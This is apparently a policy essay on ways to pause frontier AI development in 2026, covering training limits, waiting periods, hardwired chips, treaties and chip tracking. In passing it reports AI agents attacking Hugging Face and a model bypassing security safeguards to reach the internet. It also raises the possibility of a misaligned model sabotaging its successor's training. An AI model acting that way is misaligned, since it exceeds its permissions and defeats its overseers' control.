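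However, companies' scores are not yet comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so the score per token is lower. Suppose one company splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and its model scores 0.76. If a second company's model predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 1,500 tokens, it will score about 0.66 and seem to have gone well past a limit of 0.68. Scoring per character instead of per token would fix this. The companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

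Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki admits a more serious weakness. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stop at the agreed perplexity and keep making its model more dangerous. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity either, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so the exact position of the limit will matter a great deal. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Perplexity alone might work as an early warning, but it would be a poor way to define what a treaty allows.

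### Waiting periods for new models

Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as a subject for global talks in September, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. On 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will start with a 14-day trial, which it may lengthen.

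This limit addresses the process that many researchers fear most, and it barely affects customers because it does not change what companies sell. But it gains little time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

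A simplified calculation makes this clearer. For each generation of models,

delay = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new model)

If every new AI model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days, which adds up to 120 days over six generations. The forecasting model is far more complicated and gives 126 days. The close match is partly luck, but the main effect is the same. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

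Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day trial. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude will go through six more generations once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add only 84 days. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down.

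A stronger argument for the wait is that evaluators could use the two or three months to look for signs of deception in a model before it influences its successor. Otherwise, a misaligned model might sabotage the next one's training within days. Amodei also argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

A longer-lasting restriction would slow progress more. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Banning all AI assistance in capabilities research would therefore nearly halve the speed of progress, and slow it further as the assistants got better. According to AI Frontiers, inspectors inside the companies could verify a ban on autonomous AI research, in which models work without human direction.

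Any such rule must define capabilities research. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety from its 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that the company decides which work is exempt. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to make that decision for thousands of projects. Exempting too little would delay safety research, while exempting too much would let a company use its new model to work on the next one from the first day.

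### Chips that cannot train new models

In October 2026, an interdisciplinary group of researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would prevent frontier training by changing the chips. Three members of the group, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley, explain the idea in Mint. Factories would switch from chips that can train models to chips that run approved models fast but are impractical for training a new frontier model. Once the new chips were available in large numbers, governments would phase out the older ones. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

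One suitable type of chip has the structure and weights of a single approved model built into its circuits. Its owner cannot load another model or adjust the weights, so the chip is useless for training. Companies already make chips like this, but few customers want hardware tied to a model they expect to replace within months. A pause would make the chips more attractive because the approved model would stay current for years.

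This would cost the economy less than shutting down data centres, since people could keep using AI and might even get it faster. Scientists who need ordinary chips for other work could use them in what the group calls scientific preserves, where international authorities would oversee declared projects. But if users discovered a dangerous flaw in a hardwired model, its developer could filter its inputs and outputs but could not retrain the model on those chips. The companies whose models received approval might also become privileged monopolists, a risk that the three professors acknowledge and would address through regulation.

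A rule about production would be fairly easy for inspectors to check, because few factories can make advanced chips and those factories depend on even fewer suppliers. Existing chips are a bigger problem. The professors admit that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of chips that can train models. Until governments have retired most of those chips, the hardwired pause depends on the same monitoring as a limit on training compute. The pause would gradually become stronger, whereas a fixed compute limit becomes weaker as training methods improve.

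### Setting the limit by breakout time

Whichever quantity an agreement restricts, its authors need some way to choose the number. They could pick the highest level that seems safe in itself. But a country that stopped just below a dangerous capability could then cross the line before anyone reacted. It makes more sense to begin with breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. The nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea, with a target of at least one year. The condition for a workable limit is

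breakout time > detection time + response time

Detection time runs from the start of the violation until other countries are sure enough of it to act. Response time covers everything after that, including the arguments over what to do and the time sanctions or other measures take to work.

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, but this example assumes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times MIRI's upper limit. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips finish the run in about 145 days, and 10,000 chips take about four years. The table also shows how long the run would take if better methods cut the required compute to a quarter.

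| Chips available to the violator | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 50,000 | 289 days | 72 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 36 days |
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | 4 days |

If other countries would need three months to detect the violation and six more to stop it, the training run has to take more than nine months. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by the number of operations that one chip performs in nine months gives a maximum of about 53,000 chips. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would finish four months before other countries could stop it, while one with 10,000 would finish more than three years after that point. Since the assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three, a cautious negotiator would try to keep any unmonitored group of chips below about 18,000. MIRI's limit of 16 is far stricter, partly because many small groups could add up to a large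 one and partly because methods will improve.

These figures are for a secret project. A government could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using every chip in its monitored data centres. With a million chips, the training run would take about two weeks, and other countries could hardly agree on a response in that time. Lowering the legal limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would make almost no difference, because the violator would have nearly the whole run ahead of it either way. To lengthen the breakout time for an open violation, countries would have to hold fewer chips that can train models, or make those chips unusable without the other parties' consent. This is a strong argument for the hardwired pause, under which a government that expelled the inspectors would be left mostly with chips that can only run approved models.

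A violator needs time for research as well as training, and AI assistance can greatly shorten both. A hidden project with 20,000 chips might need a year of research and then two years for the training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives a breakout time of about three years. If AI assistants doubled the speed of the research and found methods that cut the required compute to a quarter, research and training would take about six months each. The breakout time would fall to about one year with the same number of chips.

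The assistants would also improve as the project used each intermediate model to build the next, so the last steps toward a dangerous capability could take much less time than earlier steps of the same size. This is the main difference from uranium, since having half the material for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half. An AI model that is harmless in itself may still be too capable to permit, because it would help a violator build a dangerous one before anyone could intervene.

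Negotiators could permit a stronger model and compensate by allowing fewer chips, or they could allow more chips and require companies to delete their strongest models. Deletion has a limited effect because thousands of people already have copies of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that these are only about four months behind the best closed models, so deleting every better closed model would set a violator back by little more than four months at the recent pace of progress.

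## Choosing between company pledges, national laws and a treaty

Governments that want to limit AI training, research or chips can rely on company pledges, sponsor such pledges, pass national laws or sign a treaty, in order from least to most binding. They have to weigh how soon a commitment can take effect against how reliably it will be kept. A company can stop training a model on the day its managers decide to, but they can change their minds the next day, and their decision does not bind anyone else. A treaty is more binding but can take years to negotiate.

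### When one company slows down

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and suspended work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, and complains that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

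On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

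Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models in testing did things their developers had not planned or had prohibited.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, one company's pause can do little to slow the frontier as a whole:

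time gained ≤ the smaller of the length of the pause and the lead over the next developer

If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause would delay the frontier by at most six weeks. A six-month pause would delay it by only three months, because the rival would take the lead halfway through. If Anthropic were not ahead, its pause would not delay the frontier. Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed the leap in its latest Gemini model to self-improvement.

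Amodei hopes other companies will copy good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them. This has worked at least once, when OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encourages others to do the same. It is also easier for companies to copy a practice that helps them hire than a pause that loses them market share.

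If a company voluntarily pauses development, nobody outside it can prevent it from resuming. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also says self-regulation is insufficient because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public.

### When several companies slow down together

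Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out how frontier developers could stop together when one of them discovers a dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or developing biological weapons.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
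3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who also stop work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Everyone who pauses would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They therefore could not release the weights of frontier models, because nobody can withdraw weights that others have downloaded.

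Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as similar. The second omission could cause as much trouble as the first. A narrow definition of "similar" could let competitors continue with slightly different models, while a broad one might stop the whole industry over a single failed test.

The scheme has four versions. In the first, pausing is completely voluntary, and only public pressure encourages it. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, a law requires them to run the tests and to pause. Voluntary pausing could start immediately, but any company that ignored the pressure could undermine it. A contract could make a company liable for breaking its promise, but only if the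 company had signed it.

When OpenAI paused in September, it had no agreement with its competitors that they would pause too, so they could keep working on similar models. OpenAI now wants developers to adopt common standards. However, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, its proposal gives governments no specific role and does not state what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

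American competition law is a serious obstacle to agreements between AI companies to pace development. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, such as the one for cooperative research, give only partial protection.

In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request to Congress and regulators, for an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want to keep out competitors. Some smaller companies share that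 suspicion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said he saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which OpenAI had already been doing for several weeks.

The disagreement over antitrust law is partly about what the companies want to discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which lets competitors share technical information about threats. That statement would probably cover a warning about a dangerous flaw in a model. It may not cover an agreement about the pace of development, the capabilities of future models or their release dates, which are what a pause has to limit.

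Alaga and Schuett suggest that notifying developers through a third party might avoid some of the legal problems. The Justice Department can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would object. Otherwise, the companies need a law that orders all of them to pause, so that they don't have to agree with one another to do it.

### The White House Accord

A government can also sponsor company pledges without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of controls. First, companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and use, and ensure that the models do not break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside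 auditor or evaluator checks them too. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord needed no legislation, so companies could begin at once. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary. Although Trump called it "morally binding", nobody can enforce it in court. It also does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality.

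Even perfect compliance would not gain much time. The four layers concern how carefully a company works, so a company could satisfy all of them while training new models as fast as it liked. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards, but discussing release dates at those meetings would raise the same antitrust problem.

The accord may still make a later law easier to introduce, because the companies should already have internal teams, outside auditors and board committees in place. Congress could then require by law what they already do. Until a law passes, a company that regrets signing can quietly do less than it pledged, and the accord doesn't cover developers that never signed it.

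### National laws

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law for frontier companies that makes compliance compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Diario TI and Mynavi News set out the five principles he proposed on 30 November:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, as well as when they released it. They would also report serious incidents.
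2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, under a system similar to banking supervision.
4. Companies would have to observe the waiting period of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, which an agency could extend.
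5. Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the thresholds, for which Amodei does not suggest any values.

Only the last two principles would necessarily slow anyone down, although regulators could also use the second to stop a particular model. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

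Anthropic had already suggested in June which companies such a law should bind. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would spare small companies the paperwork, but it would also exempt a start-up that trained a frontier model for $900 million and had not sold anything yet. The compute threshold is ten times the level above which MIRI would prohibit training.

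A law like this could take years to have any effect. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation estimated four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule. Several congressional committees would have to approve the bill, and 60 senators would have to vote to end debate. Congress would then have to fund an agency, which would hire staff, publish a draft rule, respond to comments and issue a final version. The drafting and comments alone often take 12 to 24 months, and a judge could still suspend the rule if companies sued.

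Congress can move faster after a disaster. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts, about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation became law 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. Rulemaking would add 12 to 24 months, for a total of 20 to 46 months, not counting the time needed to set up an agency or defend the rule in court. Another commenter objected that Congress can pass a bill within days in an acute emergency, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

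Legislators can also save time by writing duties directly into the statute. A California senator introduced SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Congress could probably enact Amodei's reporting requirements the same way. Capability thresholds would take longer, because an agency would have to set them and keep revising them.

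The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already require companies to pace development, without waiting for Congress and with little time to set up the system. The commenter disagrees, because no existing statute mentions training runs or capability limits. The president might try to use emergency economic powers, but the Supreme Court has ruled that these do not authorise peacetime tariffs. It would probably be sceptical of another novel use. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industry, but Congress meant it to increase production. Companies might obey an order with a weak legal basis, as they did when Washington restricted their models in the summer, but a foreign government could hardly rely on such an order.

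*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's principles have met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Lotz, however, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions. Legislators who want restrictions would do well to draft a bill before the next serious incident.

The United States and China could each pass a law with the same limits, without signing a treaty. Each could start as soon as its own law was ready. But either could repeal its law after a change of government or policy, and neither would have a right to inspect the other's data centres. Parallel laws would therefore be a weak basis for a long halt, but they would suit modest limits, which a country could keep for a few months without much danger even if the other was cheating.

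### What a treaty adds, and how long it takes

A treaty would give each state a legal claim on the others and could give inspectors access to their territory. Because a treaty binds states, each state would still need national laws to bind its own companies. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate would have to consent. A president can avoid that vote by making a political commitment instead, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but a successor can drop such a commitment more easily, as Donald Trump did in 2018.

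Two countries can reach an agreement fairly quickly. The United States and Russia began negotiating the New START nuclear treaty in spring 2009, and it took effect in February 2011. But they had almost four decades of earlier arms control agreements to build on, and they already knew how to count each other's missiles. The United States and China have no comparable experience with AI.

Negotiators would also have to create some body to run the treaty. The main designs divide its functions differently:

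| Function | Council led by the US and China | Agency on the atomic model | Joint development project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits and standards | The council sets limits, and a technical body coordinates them | States agree on limits in the treaty, and the agency writes detailed standards | The project's governing board sets its own, and a treaty restricts outside work |
| Inspecting | The technical body, along with American and Chinese intelligence | The agency's inspectors | Members watch the project from inside, and inspectors look for rivals outside |
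| Deciding on breaches | The council | A board of member states, which can refer serious cases to the UN Security Council | The governing board, or the states behind it |
| Building frontier models | Nobody, until the halt ends | Companies, within the limits | The project alone |

### An agency like the one for nuclear energy

Some political leaders have called for an AI agency, and the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A board of 35 member states considers their findings and can vote by simple majority that a state has broken its obligations. The board can then report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

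An AI agency built this way could employ specialists from many countries, and its findings would be more credible than accusations from a rival government. Separating inspection from punishment also helps protect the inspectors' reputation for neutrality. But such an agency would take time to build. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it was founded in July 1957.

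It could also be slow to act. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant. The IAEA board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant was revealed. In the earlier breakout example, a secret project with 100,000 chips could finish the training run in about five months.

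A further difficulty is that the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty behind most of its inspections allows the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to keep theirs, and those five accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily. In AI, the countries that most need inspection are the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to inspect the strongest powers, while the IAEA has mostly inspected weaker ones. When Washington and Moscow limited their missiles, they sent inspectors to each other's sites instead of relying on the IAEA.

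### Why MIRI wants only a few deciding states

MIRI's design resembles those agreements between Washington and Moscow. Scher and colleagues would begin with an Executive Council of the United States and China, which would govern the agreement, while a technical body coordinated the restrictions and their verification. The two countries would also gather their own intelligence, so neither would have to rely solely on the technical body to know what the other was doing. Other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development could join the council later. Ideally, nearly every country would join the agreement, but most would have no vote on changes to it.

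Scher and colleagues keep the council small mainly so that it can respond quickly and change the rules. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to a third every year, a limit that took two years to amend would be nine times too high by the time the amendment came into force. International rules can take even longer to change. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's board took until 1997 to approve a stronger standard agreement on inspections, and states could still choose whether to sign it.

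Each additional state with a veto makes agreement less likely. If every state independently had a 90% chance of supporting an urgent change, two states would both support it 81% of the time, but ten would all support it only 35% of the time. Majority voting would avoid this problem, but the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on something they consider vital to their security.

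A council of two cannot formally condemn either member without that member's consent, because neither can outvote the other. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have the same problem, because both countries can veto sanctions in the Security Council. In practice, each country would have to decide for itself whether the other was complying and whether to stay in the agreement. The independent intelligence in MIRI's design therefore matters more than the council's voting rules.

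The council would be better suited to dealing with other countries, since the United States and China could act together without waiting for a larger board. But those countries would have to obey limits they had no part in setting. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think decision-making power should reflect who can make the agreement work. The arrangement is easier to justify as an emergency measure than as a permanent way to govern a technology that affects everyone.

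### Building advanced AI together

Under a joint development project, several countries would pool their researchers and chips and prohibit frontier development elsewhere. The countries would no longer have to fear that a rival was about to overtake them, so the project could take as long as it needed for safety tests. Members could also agree in advance on how to share the benefits.

The United States made a similar proposal for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all nuclear activities that could threaten world security. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the new controls were working. An AI project could fail for the same reason if the leading country insisted on keeping its best models during the transition.

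A joint project also requires more trust than a halt. Members would have to share many of the methods they now try to keep secret from one another, and a member that left could take that knowledge with it. The country hosting the data centres could seize them and the world's strongest models, leaving it far closer to a dangerous capability than a country that broke out of MIRI's halt. Members could reduce this risk by dividing the data centres between countries or by installing chips that work only with the consent of several governments.

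Scher and colleagues reject both government licensing and a joint project to avoid a race, because nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence. An international team could make the same fatal mistake as a company. The project would become more attractive if researchers first learned how to recognise a safe design. Until then, its members would need a rule about when to stop, just as competing companies do.

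## Finding and tracking the chips

The body that runs an agreement has to know where the world's AI chips are before it can check what anyone does with them. The chips for a large training run are hard to hide, because someone has to make, buy, house and power them. Inspectors can also count chips without learning anything about the models that run on them, so companies risk exposing fewer secrets by letting inspectors in.

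### A supply chain with few suppliers

Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip, and at one stage there is only one.

| Stage | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced kind |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon (United States), Huawei (China) |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) for most AI chips, Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) |
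| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |

Inspectors at TSMC and the three big memory makers would see nearly every new AI chip produced outside China. They could also check one company's records against another's. For example, each Nvidia H100 contains five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers delivered ten million stacks for H100s and Nvidia reported only 1.5 million finished chips, inspectors would want to know what happened to the other 2.5 million.

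The main gap is in China, where SMIC manufactures Huawei's AI chips with older lithography machines. These chips are fewer and weaker than TSMC's, but American sales records don't cover them, so China would have to open its factories to inspectors. Scher and colleagues also warn that the bottlenecks in the supply chain are more likely to ease the longer governments wait.

### How many chips there are

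Nobody has a complete count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated around the beginning of 2026 that companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, and that the total was doubling about every seven months. If that pace continued, it would reach roughly 45 million by December. Epoch AI works largely from companies' revenue and estimates of chip prices, so the true number could be quite different. Sales figures also cannot show where the chips are now or whether they still work.

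Estimates by country are rougher. In a 2025 study of large computing clusters, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power it could identify was in the United States and 15% was in China. But the study covered only 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose what they have. Ownership is probably quite concentrated, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta likely to own more than half of the world's AI computing power. An inspectorate could therefore account for most of the stock by dealing with a few dozen companies. The rest belongs to many smaller owners.

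The figures for smuggling are the least certain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Court cases reveal only a small part of this smuggling. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At the price MIRI uses, about $31,000 per chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips.

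These numbers look worrying compared with the earlier breakout example, in which a cautious negotiator wanted to keep any unmonitored group below about 18,000 chips. That limit is about 0.1% of a stock of 15 million chips, or 0.04% of 45 million. The median estimate for smuggling in 2024 alone is nearly eight times that limit. But smuggled chips go to many buyers, most of whom want them for ordinary business. A government that wanted to use them for a secret training run would first have to collect them in a few places and find enough electricity.

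### Declaring the chips and looking for the rest

A census would start with declarations. Every owner above a certain size would have to report how many chips it has, of what type and where. Inspectors would compare these reports with the records of the companies that made and sold the chips:

missing chips = chips produced − chips declared − chips known to be destroyed

With a stock of 15 million chips, a 1% error in the production figures would amount to 150,000 chips, so those figures alone could not rule out a secret project. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at factories that process tonnes of material. Chips are easier to track in one respect, because manufacturers can give each one a serial number. If 2,000 chips from one delivery are missing, inspectors can question the reseller who bought them.

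Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies also search for undeclared chips, using supply-chain records, public sources, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a suspicious site.

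Power consumption is most useful for finding large sites. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 100,000 of them need around 140 megawatts. That much demand is difficult to hide from anyone who can see the grid operator's data, and satellite images would probably show the substation and cooling equipment. A site with 18,000 chips needs about 25 megawatts, which could pass for a large factory. Sixteen chips need about 22 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars.

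To find the smaller sites, inspectors would depend more on informants. The people who install the chips, repair them or write the software might report a site, particularly if the agreement offered them a reward and a safe place to live. Fewer would take the risk in a country where the government controls the press and punishes leaks severely. A government that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection to confirm or dispel the suspicion, but governments are reluctant to do so. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have this right, and none used it in the treaty's first 25 years. An AI agreement would work better if inspectors made such visits routinely, so that requesting one did not amount to a public accusation.

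### Registering new chips

New chips are easier to track because inspectors can record them before they leave the factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would let governments stop large training runs by restricting access to chips. The system would combine limits built into the hardware, regulations such as export controls and production quotas, and a way to trace chips from the factory to the user.

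A global registry would list the chips, and a chain of custody would record every transfer. Sellers would check their customers' identities, much as banks do, and someone would verify the chips' location after the sale. Authorities could block a sale in advance, or seize chips and fine data centres if an audit revealed a violation. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where employers withhold most of the tax before paying workers and auditors look for the rest later. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, especially changes to hardware, are not ready for use.

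One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how quickly it responds. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance ≈ 200 km × response time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from that server, so it is not in Beijing. A slow response is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. The owner can also disconnect the chip, in which case an inspector would have to look for it in person.

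In the Chip Security Act, American legislators have proposed requiring something similar for exported chips. Chipmakers oppose the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls such on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that they could undermine trust in American chips. The industry has an obvious commercial interest, but foreign customers may indeed hesitate to buy a chip that reports to the US government. They might accept one more readily if it reported to an international registry and Chinese chips had to do the same.

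Scher and colleagues expect that chip owners could evade remote checks if nobody knew where the chips were, for example by not installing the software update that enables them. They think physical access is necessary with present technology. Location checks would be more useful for noticing that a registered chip had disappeared than for finding an unregistered one.

### The limit of 16 chips

Once inspectors have located the chips, MIRI's agreement would move large groups of them into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. Two standard H100 servers would reach that limit, and a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would exceed it, because each B200 is more than twice as powerful as an H100.

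The chip limit is so low because larger groups of chips could reach MIRI's upper training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP much faster. In the earlier calculation, 16 chips needed about five years. If the chip limit were 1,000, far fewer universities and small companies would have to move their servers, but 1,000 chips could reach the training limit in 29 days.

A violator could combine several legal groups. Ten groups of 16 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months if they worked together at full efficiency, although ordinary internet connections would slow them down considerably. The run in the breakout example, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take nearly 2,500 such groups a year. Somebody would very probably notice 2,500 small sites exchanging data around the clock, but might not notice ten. The limit therefore protects much better against a run far above the legal maximum than against one just over it.

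The 16-chip limit would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same protection, the parties would have to reduce the limit to about five chips after one year and to fewer than one after three. Long before that, the rules would apply to equipment that many small businesses own, and eventually they would apply to home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is one reason they propose banning research into better training methods.

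### What export controls have shown

The United States has been trying for several years to track AI chips to keep the best ones out of China. This is only a partial test of what an agreement would need, because American authorities have no right to inspect data centres in China and the Chinese government has no reason to help them. Still, it has revealed some practical difficulties.

A company does not have to own a chip to use it. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an American rule of October 2023 prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not specify whether renting counted, so Chinese companies appeared free to rent time on chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY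 EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel put Malaysia's recent additions at around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Counting only the chips inside China would have seriously underestimated how much computing power Chinese companies could use.

The US government was slow to respond. In January 2025, the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world. That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS took about 18 months to issue a comprehensive replacement. If the world's stock of chips kept doubling every seven months, it grew about sixfold in that time.

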